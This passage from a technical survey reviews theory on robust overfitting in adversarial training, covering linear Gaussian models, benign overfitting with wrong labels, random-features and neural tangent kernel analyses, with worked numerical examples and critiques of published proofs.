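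With other losses, more training data may still temporarily increase clean test error. Min and colleagues also simulated a one-dimensional classifier that minimises the number of misclassified examples under attack, which does not involve the formula. With μ = σ = 1 and ε between 0.7 and 1, clean test error rose and then fell as the training set grew. In the published version of the paper, they suggest the intuition that more examples give a better picture of the data but also give the attacker more to corrupt.

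They also construct a case in which more data provably raises the clean error rate. The inputs lie at N positions along a line, with the positive class at height μ and the negative class at height −μ, and the classifier is a boundary whose height can differ at each position. Without data, the boundary stays at zero and separates the classes perfectly. To protect a positive training example against an attack of size ε, the boundary must drop to μ − ε at that position. If ε is larger than 2μ, the boundary falls below the negative class, so the classifier misclassifies every clean negative input there. Each newly seen position adds another such error. With ten positions, the expected clean error is 5% after one example and 33% after ten.

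Under linear loss, more data does harm only when the attack exceeds the mean, and in the boundary example only when it exceeds the full distance between the classes. Min and colleagues acknowledge that attacks in practice usually don't exceed the signal, and say they included this regime mainly for completeness. But in their simulation of a support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with a margin-based loss, more data raised the clean test loss even at ε = 0.7, below the mean of 1 in each coordinate.

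None of these results describes robust overfitting in the strict sense. The theorems vary the number of examples, not the length of training. They also assume the learner has already found the exact minimum, so they cannot explain why a network loses robustness between epochs 100 and 200 on a fixed training set.

### Adversarial training can widen or narrow the gap

Chen and colleagues compare the clean test loss of an adversarially trained classifier with that of a standard one. The wrong formula doubles this difference but doesn't change how it varies with the number of training examples. For μ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the correct difference is 0.06 with one example, 0.11 with four and 0.01 with 25. Both classifiers improve as examples are added, but the standard one improves faster at first. As ε approaches μ, the difference keeps growing up to arbitrarily large numbers of examples, and for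 ε above μ it never stops growing.

Adversarial training can also outperform standard training in one-dimensional regression. With a single Gaussian example, standard least squares returns the slope y/x, whose expected squared error is infinite because x may be close to zero. Adversarial training sets the slope to zero whenever |x| is below ε, which keeps the error finite.

*Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (Hayes, 2020) uses the same Gaussian model to study the gap between test and training loss. The motivation is privacy, since a large gap makes it easier to tell whether a particular example was in the training set. Hayes measures the gap in clean loss, but under linear loss the attack adds the same ε‖w‖₁ to training and test loss, so the result also gives the robust generalization gap of the adversarially trained model.

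Hayes proves that adversarial training can make the gap wider or narrower than standard training does. If ε is below μ and the training set is larger than

n = (σ²/(2με))·log((μ + ε)/(μ − ε)),

the gap is wider. If ε = 2μ, it is narrower for every n. Hayes also uses the incorrect formula, but correcting it only halves the difference between the two gaps, so both statements hold.

The gap arises when a chance fluctuation in the training set determines a weight. In standard training, a weight changes sign when its estimated mean crosses zero, which is a distance μ from the true mean. In adversarial training, a weight becomes nonzero when the estimate crosses ε, which is a distance |μ − ε| from the true mean. If ε is half of μ, this threshold is half as far from the true mean as zero is, so chance fluctuations determine the weight more often. If ε is 2μ, the distance is the same as in standard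 training, but the weight jumps only from 0 to W instead of from −W to W.

For μ = σ = W = 1, the gaps per coordinate are as follows.

| Training examples | Standard training | Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | Adversarial, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.246 |
| 10 | 0.0017 | 0.0361 | 0.0009 |

With ten examples, the gap under adversarial training at ε = 0.5 is about 21 times as wide as under standard training. The gap shrinks in all three columns as n grows, but much faster under standard training than at ε = 0.5. For large n, the gap is widest when ε is close to μ and shrinks as ε moves away from μ in either direction. This agrees with the experiments at small radii, where the gap grows with ε.

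Hayes tested the effect of sample size by training ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a radius of 8/255. On small subsets, the loss gap under adversarial training was no larger than under standard training. As the subsets grew, the gap fell more slowly under adversarial training and ended wider, as the theorem predicts for small ε. The experiments used only this radius, so they did not test whether very strong attacks narrow the gap.

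## When does fitting the training attacks hurt a linear model, and when is it harmless?

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) compares a linear model that fits its training data exactly with a regularized one. When the data have more dimensions than examples, the exact fit is less robust even though no labels are wrong. This result is the closest linear counterpart of robust overfitting.

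### The robust risk of an exact fit

The first model is linear regression, where each input x is standard Gaussian in d dimensions and its label is y = ⟨θ*, x⟩ for a true weight vector θ* of length 1. Ridge regression minimises the average squared training error plus λ‖θ‖₂². As λ goes to zero, its solution approaches the shortest weight vector that fits every label. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the same vector.

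Training uses no attack. An ordinary ℓ2 attack would add ε‖θ‖₂ to the size of every training error, so the model could never interpolate. At test time the attacker can move x by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε, but only at right angles to θ*, which leaves the correct label unchanged.

Let a be the amount by which the trained weights fall short of θ* in its own direction, and b the length of their part at right angles to θ*. Without an attack, the prediction error e is Gaussian with variance r² = a² + b². The attacker can increase its size by εb. Since |e| averages r√(2/π), the robust risk is

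E(|e| + εb)² = r² + 2√(2/π)·εbr + ε²b².

The exact fit is the projection of θ* onto the span of the n training inputs. Projecting a vector onto a random n-dimensional subspace keeps a fraction n/d of its squared length, so a = 1 − n/d and b² = (n/d)(1 − n/d). The table uses the same radius as the simulations, ε = 0.4, and the penalty that minimises robust risk.

| d/n | Clean risk, exact fit | Robust risk, exact fit | Clean risk, best penalty | Robust risk, best penalty |
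|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.02 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1 with or without an attack. At d/n = 4, the exact fit's risk under attack is already above 1, and at d/n = 8, even the best penalty brings the risk only slightly below 1. Beyond about d/n = 9.8, the best penalty is infinite, so the best model always predicts zero. Donhauser and colleagues' theorem gives the limiting risk for every λ, and their simulations with 1,000 examples match it closely.

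### Why a penalty helps without noise

Penalties usually help by reducing the effect of label noise. In this model, noise of variance σ² would add σ²/(d/n − 1) to the clean risk of the exact fit. This term becomes small in high dimensions, so many theorists considered penalties unnecessary there.

Without noise, the penalty works by reducing b. The training inputs span only part of the space, so any combination of them that points roughly towards θ* also has a part perpendicular to θ*. This part acts like noise that the attacker can amplify. Increasing λ reduces b but increases a, and the robust risk gives more weight to b.

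Some penalty helps for every ε > 0. The exact fit is the point in the span closest to θ*, so shortening it by a small amount raises the clean risk only in proportion to the square of the change, while reducing b in direct proportion to the change. For a small enough change, the reduction in b outweighs the increase in clean risk.

Donhauser and colleagues prove their formulas only for ridge regression. They expect early stopping to help too, because it is known to resemble a ridge penalty. Their simulations support this, but they leave a formal proof to future work. The argument above proves it for this regression model. With small steps, the late iterates of gradient descent are shorter vectors than the exact fit and approach it as training continues, so the last part of training raises robust test risk while the clean training error is still falling.

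The regression result does not carry over directly to classification. Every ridge estimate lies in the span of the training inputs, and no vector in that span is closer in direction to θ* than the exact fit. The ridge penalty therefore helps only by shortening the weight vector, which does not change a classifier's decisions.

### Classification under ℓ∞ attacks

In the second model, the label is the sign of the first input coordinate, and the learner uses adversarial training with a logistic loss and an ℓ∞ attack. If the attacker may not change the first coordinate, the adversarial loss of an example is

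log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩ + εs)),

where s is the sum of the absolute weights on the other, irrelevant coordinates. For a given length of θ, s is small if few of these weights are non-zero.

A weight vector of length 1 with a weight of 0.9 on the first coordinate and the rest spread evenly over k irrelevant ones has a clean error of 14% for any k. But at ε = 0.1, its robust error rises from about 37% for k = 100 to almost 100% for k = 7,999.

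A strong penalty tends to leave few weights non-zero. It keeps the weights small, and the logistic loss is nearly linear for small weights, so an irrelevant coordinate gets a non-zero weight only if its chance correlation with the training labels exceeds ε. The linear-loss model of Min and colleagues has the same threshold. With n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, about a dozen of 7,999 irrelevant coordinates exceed it.

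As λ goes to zero, adversarial training instead maximises the smallest margin across the attacked training examples. The true classifier also gets all these examples right, but the closest of 1,000 examples to its boundary typically has a first coordinate of only about 0.001. The training inputs are almost at right angles to one another, so the learner can raise the smallest margin by putting weight on many irrelevant coordinates.

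In simulations with n = 1,000, d = 8,000 and ε = 0.1, reducing the penalty λ far beyond the point where the model classified every attacked training example correctly substantially increased robust test error. Running gradient descent without a penalty for 500,000 iterations also gave a less robust model than stopping early. An unrestricted attacker pushes about 8% of the training examples across the true boundary, which amounts to label noise, but the effect was much the same when the attack did not change the first coordinate.

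The theorem for this case covers ridge penalties when n and d grow together and ε shrinks like 1/√d. It expresses the limiting errors through a small optimization problem, which Donhauser and colleagues had to solve numerically to see that a penalty helps. They offer the explanation based on sparse weights as a conjecture. The evidence on early stopping comes only from simulations.

They also found that flipping some training labels could make the unpenalised classifier more robust, because it could then no longer fit all the attacked examples. A well-chosen penalty still worked better.

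Clean test error also rose as the linear model approached an exact fit. By contrast, in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with deep networks, clean test error fell slightly while robust error rose.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, prove a related result about which examples a linear classifier fits. Their data come from several Gaussian components. The two classes of component k are centred at distance r_k on either side of the origin, so a small r_k means hard examples. They show that logistic regression under an ℓ2 attack converges to the same maximum-margin direction as standard training, provided the attacked data are separable. A classifier trained only on component l then has a robust test error of Σₖ pₖΦ(rₖg(r_l) − ε), where pₖ is the share of component k, Φ(z) is the probability that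 a standard Gaussian exceeds z, and g increases with r_l. Training on harder examples therefore gives a less robust classifier. They also state that the difference in robust test error between hard and easy training sets always grows with ε. By their formula, however, the difference on any one component grows only until ε reaches the midpoint between the two classifiers' average margins, and then shrinks. The theorem compares classifiers trained on different data, so it supports the idea that fitting hard examples late in training causes the decline but does not prove it.

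### When adversarial training improves clean predictions

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, analyse regression with noisy labels and an unrestricted ℓ2 attack during training. They let the number of samples n and the input dimension d grow with a fixed ratio. Their main tool, the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, replaces the random n × d matrix of inputs with two random vectors. The clean and robust risks then follow from an optimization problem with five scalar variables.

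Adversarial training shrinks the weights, much as ridge regression does. Whether this lowers clean risk depends on how badly ordinary least squares suffers from noise. Suppose the label noise has variance ‖θ*‖², and measure excess clean risk in units of ‖θ*‖². Least squares then has an excess risk of

- (1 − n/d) + 1/(d/n − 1) if n is below d,
- 1/(n/d − 1) if n is above d.

At n/d = 0.5 this is 1.5, worse than the 1 from always predicting zero, so shrinking helps. At n/d = 10 it is only 0.11, so there is little noise to remove and shrinking mainly adds bias. The exact curves of Javanmard and colleagues show the same pattern. With fewer examples than dimensions, clean risk falls as the training radius grows from zero. At n/d = 10, clean risk is almost flat at first and then rises quickly.

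Both formulas go to infinity as n approaches d. As the number of dimensions grows with n fixed, clean risk therefore rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Adversarial training also shows this pattern, but a larger radius moves the peak to a higher d/n.

The attacker can also move inputs along θ*, so clean and robust risk conflict even with unlimited data. With ε = 0.5 and the same noise, the true weights have a clean risk of 1 and a robust risk of about 2.05. Scaling these weights by about 0.52 minimises robust risk, at about 1.76, but raises clean risk to 1.23. Javanmard and colleagues prove that, as n/d grows, adversarial training with a suitable radius reaches the best possible trade-off between the two. All these results describe fully trained models, so they don't cover a decline during training.

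### When memorised noise makes a model fragile

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give a simple way to tell when an accurate linear model is fragile. Under an ℓ2 attack, robust risk always lies between one and two times

clean risk + ε²‖θ‖₂².

Under an ℓ∞ attack, ‖θ‖₁ replaces ‖θ‖₂ in the robust risk. In one of their examples, each of m input values equals y/√m plus noise of variance 1/m. Giving every value a weight of 1/√m reduces clean risk to 1/m, but ‖θ‖₁ is √m. With m = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, clean risk is 0.0001 and robust risk is at least 100.

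Memorising label noise can also increase the norm of the weight vector θ. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies regression without attacks during training, where the inputs have a very large number of directions, most with low variance. If the low-variance directions have total variance v, the training inputs' components in those directions are almost orthogonal to one another and have length about √v. Fitting a label error z on one example therefore requires adding a vector of length about |z|/√v to θ, and fitting all n examples adds about σ²n/v to ‖θ‖₂², where σ² is the variance of the label noise.

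With n = 1,000, σ² = 0.1 and v = 1, that is 100, so an attack with ε = 0.1 adds at least 1 to the risk. If a million equally weak directions share the variance, the noise adds only about 0.0001 to clean risk. Hao and Zhang prove that as n grows, clean excess risk can go to zero while robust risk goes to infinity, provided σ² is much larger than v/n. Under a further condition, no ridge penalty keeps both risks small.

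Without label noise, the exact fit is a projection of the true weights, so its norm is never larger than theirs. Hao and Zhang conclude that it is always robust. This is consistent with the results of Donhauser and colleagues, whose noiseless fit is moderately worse than the best penalised one but still has bounded risk.

### Wrong labels that do no harm

If each of d coordinates has variance 1, then v is about d, and memorising becomes easy once d is much larger than n. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that an adversarially trained classifier can fit wrong labels on such data and still be almost as robust as possible.

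The inputs are μ or −μ plus noise in every coordinate, and a small share of the labels is wrong. The proof shows that the training losses on all examples stay within a constant factor of one another, so mislabeled examples never dominate the weights. The sum w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is therefore a rough approximation of the trained classifier.

Take n = 50, d = 100,000, ‖μ‖₂² = 1,000 and five wrong labels. Since 45 examples pull w towards μ and five pull it away, w contains 40μ, and its total length is about 2,570. The score of a mislabelled training example, counted as positive if it matches the wrong label, has two parts:

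- its own noise contributes about d = 100,000,
- the signal contributes −40 × 1,000 = −40,000.

The classifier therefore fits the wrong label, with a margin of about 23 after dividing by the length of w. A new example's noise did not contribute to w, so its average margin towards the correct class is 40,000/2,570 ≈ 15.6, and its noise shifts this by only about 1. An ℓ2 attack of radius 1 also reduces the margin by only 1. The classifier withstands this attack on every training example, including those with wrong labels, and still classifies new examples correctly.

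An ℓ∞ attack is more dangerous because it removes ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. In this example, a radius of 0.05 removes about 12.7 of the 15.6.

The theorem requires d to be at least of order both n² log n and n‖μ‖₂², and the attack radius to be below a constant. Under these conditions, if n is fixed and ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than d^(1/4), robust error under ℓ2 attacks approaches the share of wrong labels as d grows. In experiments with 50 training examples and 10% wrong labels, robust error fell steadily towards 10% as d increased when ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.3 or d^0.4. When ‖μ‖₂ was d^0.2, robust error fell and then rose. Training error reached zero in every case.

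Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, call this result questionable because it comes without a proof that robust training error becomes small. The error does become small in the limit of infinite training, since the classifier converges to the one with the largest margin on the attacked examples, and that margin is positive by assumption. But the guaranteed convergence is extremely slow, with an error of order log n/log t after t steps. For networks with one hidden layer and similar data, they prove that robust training loss goes to zero. Robust test error again approaches the share of wrong labels if the radius is small enough.

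### A transformer with three regimes

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove a similar result for a simplified vision transformer. The network divides an image into patches, weights them with an attention layer, and then applies a fixed linear layer. As in the patch data of Li and Li, one patch contains a signal and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Here the signal has length ‖μ‖₂ and its direction depends on the class. The attacker can move each patch by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm.

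The result depends on the radius:

1. If ε is below ‖μ‖₂ by at least a logarithmic factor, the attention layer learns to focus on the signal, much as in standard training. This requires n‖μ‖₂²/(σ²d) to be at least a constant.
2. If ε is larger but still below a constant fraction of ‖μ‖₂, the attack cancels what the attention layer would learn. The layer gives all patches nearly equal weight, so the network behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more examples, and more training steps by a factor equal to the number of patches.
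3. If ε is at least ‖μ‖₂, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two regimes, robust training loss becomes small, and robust test error is at most

exp(−C·(‖μ‖₂²/σ²)·(1 − ε/‖μ‖₂)²)

for some constant C.

Failure begins at a smaller radius than the one given for the third regime. The two class signals are at right angles, so an attacker with ε = 0.71‖μ‖₂ can make them identical, and any classifier is then wrong at least half the time.

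The title's "benign overfitting" also has a weaker meaning, because the training set contains no wrong labels. The theorem shows that the network can fit noisy images and still generalize, but it doesn't show that the network can do so after memorising wrong labels. In the main experiments, ε was 5% of ‖μ‖₂, well below the radius at which the theory predicts trouble. On synthetic data, success depended on n‖μ‖₂²/(σ²d) roughly as predicted.

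### Which condition decides the outcome?

The table compares the main assumptions, leaving out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Model | Label noise | Dimension | Signal | Radius | Outcome of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, all directions equal | none | d/n fixed, above 1 | true weights of length 1 | any ε > 0 | less robust than with a penalty |
| Logistic regression, ℓ∞ attack | none | d/n fixed | one coordinate sets the label | of order 1/√d | less robust than with a penalty |
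| Regression, many weak directions | σ² far above v/n | many more weak directions than examples | true weights of bounded length | any fixed ε > 0 | robust risk grows without limit |
| Linear classifier, ℓ2 attack | few wrong labels | at least n² and n‖μ‖₂² | ‖μ‖₂ far above d^(1/4) | below a constant | near-optimal robust error |
| One-hidden-layer network | few wrong labels | at least n²(1 + ε²) and n‖μ‖₂² | strong compared with ε | at most ‖μ‖₂, smaller for robust test error | near-optimal robust error |
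| Vision transformer | none | at least n⁴ | n‖μ‖₂² at least σ²d | below a fraction of ‖μ‖₂ | robust error near zero |

Fitting the training attacks exactly can hurt a linear model even without label noise, and it can be harmless even when some labels are wrong. High dimension does not guarantee a harmless fit either. In Chen, Cao and Gu's experiments with ‖μ‖₂ = d^0.2, adding dimensions eventually increased robust error.

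A linear classifier's robustness depends on how much of a new example's margin remains after the attack. On average, the margin is ⟨w, μ⟩/‖w‖₂, and the attack removes ε under the ℓ2 norm or ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ under the ℓ∞ norm. Fitting the training attacks is harmless if the average margin left after the attack is several times the example's random noise. Memorisation can reduce this remaining margin by making the learned direction less accurate or, under ℓ∞ attacks, by spreading weight over many coordinates. In the logistic model of Donhauser and colleagues, the two classes touch, which leaves many new examples with almost no margin even before the attack.

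Nobody has shown whether natural images meet this condition, and the theorems on harmless fitting do not settle the question. For 50,000 images, n² log n is about 27 billion, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The published version of the linear-classification paper adds experiments in which overfitting becomes harmful when the data violate the paper's assumptions.

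## Do the linear results carry over to very wide networks?

Two approximations make a very wide network linear in the weights being trained, so methods for linear regression apply to it. In both of the resulting models, more width or longer training makes the network less robust. But both assume that the network's features stay fixed, whereas the features of real networks change during adversarial training.

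### Two ways to make a network linear

The simpler approximation is the random-features model. This is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights wⱼ keep their random initial values, so training changes only the output weights θⱼ. With N hidden units and activation function φ, it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ θⱼ φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩).

The hidden layer turns each input into a fixed list of N numbers, and training is linear regression on that list.

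The second approximation lets every weight move, but only slightly. Close to the initial weights θ₀,

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ⟨∇f(θ₀; x), θ − θ₀⟩,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The right side is linear in θ, though not in x. In a very wide network many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, so the approximation can hold throughout training. This regime is known as lazy training.

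The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(θ₀; x), ∇f(θ₀; x′)⟩ measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Let K without arguments be the n × n matrix of its values on the training examples, and r the list of training errors. With squared loss and very small steps,

dr/dt = −Kr.

The part of r along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ therefore shrinks like e^(−λt). If two eigenvalues are 10 and 0.1, the network has fitted the first part almost completely by t = 1, while about 90% of the second remains to be fitted.

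Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, connected this order of learning with robustness. They split the predictions of fixed-kernel networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 into one part per eigenvector and attacked each part separately. The parts with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns first, tended to be robust. Many later parts predicted the class well but failed under attack. A wide network can therefore lose robustness even during standard training.

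### More width can raise robust risk

*The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (Hassani and Javanmard, 2022) analyses adversarial training of the random-features model. Each input x is standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and its label is ⟨β, x⟩ plus noise of variance σ², where β has length 1. Training minimises the squared error under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε.

Hassani and Javanmard derive an exact formula for robust risk in the limit where the number of hidden units N, the number of examples n and the dimension d grow together, with N/d and n/d fixed. They first find the form of the worst perturbation, then replace the random features with Gaussian ones that have the same correlations. Finally, they apply the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, which Javanmard and colleagues used for linear regression. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 match the formula closely.

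In linear regression the number of weights equals the input dimension, so nobody can vary one without the other. Here N can grow while d stays fixed. Without an attacker, the risk shows double descent and is lowest at infinite width. With an attacker, the results differ:

- With n/d = 3, no noise and ε up to 0.5, robust risk is lowest at a finite width with N above n, and it rises beyond that width.
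- With ε = 0.1 and at least 100 examples per dimension, robust risk in one setting rises over the whole range of widths.
- With n/d = 3 and ε of 1 or more, robust risk rises to a peak and then falls, but it always stays above 1 + σ², the risk of a model that always predicts zero.

The third result is less striking than it looks, because such strong attacks leave little to learn. Without noise, the best rescaling of the true weights β has a robust risk of 0.90 at ε = 1, and at ε = 2 no rescaling does better than setting the weights to zero.

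These findings seem to conflict with Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness, under which a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Hassani and Javanmard answer that a robust model doesn't have to fit the training data exactly. A narrower model may stay smooth by leaving the noise unfitted.

The theorem compares fully trained models of different widths, so it does not cover a rise in robust test error during training. It also conflicts with Li and Li's CIFAR-10 experiment, in which wider networks were more robust on test images.

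### Adversarial training that ends where standard training ends

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, use the tangent kernel to track a single adversarial training run over time. They limit the attacker's search rather than the size of the perturbation. For each training example, the attacker follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for a fixed time, at a rate that sets the strength of the attack.

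Take a network with one output and squared loss, and let rᵢ be its error on the clean example xᵢ. In the linearised network, Fu and Wang hold the gradient of the output with respect to the input at its initial value, with length gᵢ. If the attacker searches for a time S at rate aᵢ, the error grows exponentially, and the attack multiplies it by

cᵢ = exp(gᵢ² aᵢ S).

Training then follows dr/dt = −KCr, where C is the diagonal matrix of the factors cᵢ. Fu and Wang give the solution as

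f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−KΞ(t))) (y − f₀(X)).

Here f₀ is the initial network, f₀(X) lists its outputs on the training inputs, y lists the labels, and k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training inputs. The attack enters only through the diagonal matrix Ξ(t), whose entries are

ξᵢ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ cᵢ(τ) dτ.

Without an attack, every cᵢ is 1 and every ξᵢ is t. With an attack, each example has its own training time ξᵢ, which advances cᵢ times as fast as t. If all the factors cᵢ were equal, adversarial training would pass through the same networks as standard training, only sooner. Any gain in robustness therefore has to come from differences between the factors.

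For example, suppose two training examples have labels +1 and −1, the initial outputs are zero, and K has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The attack multiplies the first error by 1 and the second by 3. The table shows the size of the remaining clean errors.

| Time | No attack, both examples | Attack, first example | Attack, second example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
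| 10 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |

At first the attacked run concentrates on the second example, and its network differs from the standard run's. Later, both runs fit both labels. Every weight update is a combination of the same n gradients, and only one set of weights that such updates can reach fits all the labels, so both runs end at the same network. In the formula, e^(−KΞ(t)) goes to zero, so the final network doesn't depend on the matrix Ξ.

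The published proof has a gap. It multiplies matrix exponentials as if their order did not matter, which is correct only if the factors cᵢ keep the same proportions throughout training. The conclusion survives without the formula. Since every cᵢ is at least 1, the quantity rᵀK⁻¹r satisfies

d(rᵀK⁻¹r)/dt = −2rᵀCr ≤ −2λ · rᵀK⁻¹r,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. If λ is positive, the errors go to zero whatever the attack strengths. Fu and Wang suggest that strong attacks might prevent this convergence, but the inequality rules that out within their linearised model.

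### Does this explain the rise?

The theory of Fu and Wang describes how one network changes during training, whereas most theories of robust overfitting bound the gap between robust training and test error or compare fully trained models. If the network is ever more robust than one trained without attacks, its robust test error must rise later, because training eventually turns it into that other network. Early stopping helps because it ends training before the effect of the attacks fades.

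The theorem does not prove that the network is ever more robust than its standard counterpart. The results of Tsilivis and Kempe make a robust early phase plausible, but they also apply to standard training, where robust overfitting hardly occurs on CIFAR-10.

A more serious problem is that robust training error keeps falling during robust overfitting. It would have to rise along with robust test error, because attackers can fool a standard network on its training images too. At the end of training, the networks also still withstand attacks on about half of the test images, far more than a standard network would.

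The mismatch probably comes from how Fu and Wang model the attack. Their attacker multiplies the existing error, so the attack has no effect on an example with no clean error. An ordinary attacker with radius ε can still change the output on such an example. The linearised network also uses weight gradients computed at the clean images, so training never directly penalises sensitivity to perturbations.

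Fu and Wang prove that, for smooth activation functions, the linearised network approximates the wide one over any fixed training time as width goes to infinity. The attack's effect disappears only as training time goes to infinity. A network of finite width may leave the linear regime before then.

### Choosing the clocks directly

Fu and Wang also turned the formula into an algorithm, Adv-NTK, which trains an infinitely wide network by adjusting the entries of Ξ. They built the kernel from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 2,000 for validation. All entries start at zero. In each round, the algorithm attacks a batch of validation images with PGD and changes the entries to reduce the squared loss on the attacked images.

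The table compares robust test accuracy in per cent under ℓ∞ attacks. "Fixed kernel" is the infinitely wide network after unlimited standard training.

| Network and radius | Adversarial training, finite width | Fixed kernel | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers, 4/255 | 30.6 | 9.9 | 27.4 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers, 4/255 | 28.7 | 16.2 | 29.0 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers, 4/255 | 10.0 | 24.4 | 30.9 |
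| Convolutional, 3 layers, 8/255 | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers, 8/255 | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |

Adv-NTK is clearly more robust than the fixed kernel. Its largest leads over finite networks were in settings where those networks scored at or near chance (10%). On SVHN at 4/255, a four-layer convolutional network reached 58.5% with ordinary adversarial training, while Adv-NTK reached 31.7%. On CIFAR-10, Adv-NTK also did not beat the best checkpoint of the finite networks.

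Fu and Wang take the results as support for their theory, but much of the improvement may come from stopping early. They did not test standard training with early stopping, which is what setting all entries of Ξ to the same finite number gives. On CIFAR-10, Adv-NTK takes 50 steps of length 0.1 from zero, so the 100,000 entries of Ξ can average at most 0.016 in size, whereas the fixed-kernel baseline corresponds to infinitely large entries.

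### A proved rise without adversarial training

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that robust risk falls and later rises in very wide ReLU networks, though their result is for standard training on noisy labels. The task is regression in a fixed number of dimensions d, and the attacker can move each test input by up to ε in ℓ2 distance.

Let s measure the smoothness of the true function, with s above d/2. If training stops at a time of order n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), robust risk in two or more dimensions is at most of order

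ε² + n^(−2s/(2s+d)),

and no method can achieve a better rate. After a time of n^(1+6/d), robust risk is at least of order σ² log(nε^d), provided that nε^d grows without limit. With n = 1,000, d = 5 and s = 3, the two times are about 43 and 4 million, leaving constants aside. The theorems do not locate the start of the rise between them.

The logarithm comes from label noise. The attacker can move a typical test input to any of about nε^d training inputs, and a fully trained network reproduces the noisy label at each of them. The attacker can choose the one with the largest noise, and the square of that noise is about 2σ² log(nε^d).

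Images do not meet this condition. For CIFAR-10 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, nε^d is about 10^−920, so an attacker almost never reaches a training image. In Hou and colleagues' simulations, clean risk also fell and then rose, unlike clean error in most adversarial training experiments. They also prove a version in which clean risk goes to zero as n grows while robust risk still diverges, but it uses a specially built kernel with a narrow spike at every training input.

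Hao and Zhang extend their result on harmful memorisation from linear regression to two-layer networks in the tangent-kernel regime. Hou and colleagues object that the extension's assumptions effectively reduce the network to a linear model.

### Can a lazy network be robust at all?

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang et al., 2022) proves that two-layer ReLU networks are vulnerable to small input perturbations if their weights stay close to their initial values. The result covers networks with W hidden units in which each unit's weights move by at most a constant divided by √W. For inputs of length 1 in d dimensions, the output is of order 1 but its gradient with respect to the input has length of order √d, so a single step of length about 1/√d along the gradient is enough to change the predicted class. With high probability over the initial weights, every network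 whose weights stay within this limit has a robust error of at least 90%, whatever algorithm trained it, including adversarial training.

If this holds for the networks of Fu and Wang, those networks have little robustness to lose. The networks in the theorem have no bias terms, so multiplying an input by a positive number never changes its predicted class, and the perturbation needed to change that class grows in proportion to the input's length. This answers Fu and Wang's objection that real inputs do not all have length 1. For a CIFAR-10 image of length 30, 30/√3,072 is about 0.54, close to the usual ℓ2 radius.

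The width condition is more restrictive. Ignoring constants, the width W must lie between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). For d = 3,072, the lower limit is about 230 million and the upper limit is about 960, so no width qualifies. Some widths qualify only when d exceeds about 3 million.

The experiments show the same effect at ordinary sizes. Wang and colleagues trained networks adversarially to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and after each step moved the weights back into a region around their initial values. With d = 784 and a perturbation radius of 0.2, robust accuracy dropped to zero when each unit's weights had to stay within about 25/√W of their initial values. When the weights could move slightly farther, the networks became completely robust. For W = 1,000, the threshold is 0.79, about 3% of the initial length of each unit's weight vector.

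### The kernel moves, then settles

Tsilivis and Kempe measured the tangent kernel of a deep convolutional network during adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The kernel rotated further and faster than in standard training, and put more weight on its largest eigenvalues. After a few epochs it almost stopped changing. They suggest that the later part of training may follow linear dynamics, as earlier studies had found for standard training. A fixed-kernel theory might then apply to adversarial training if it used the learned kernel instead of the initial one.

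Loo, Hasani and colleagues, in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, tested what a learned kernel contributes. They trained ResNet-18 adversarially at a radius of 4/255, froze its kernel, and used that kernel to fit a new linear model on clean images only. On CIFAR-10 this model reached 55.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the adversarially trained network itself. A linear model fitted with the kernel from around epoch 10 reached 62.1%.

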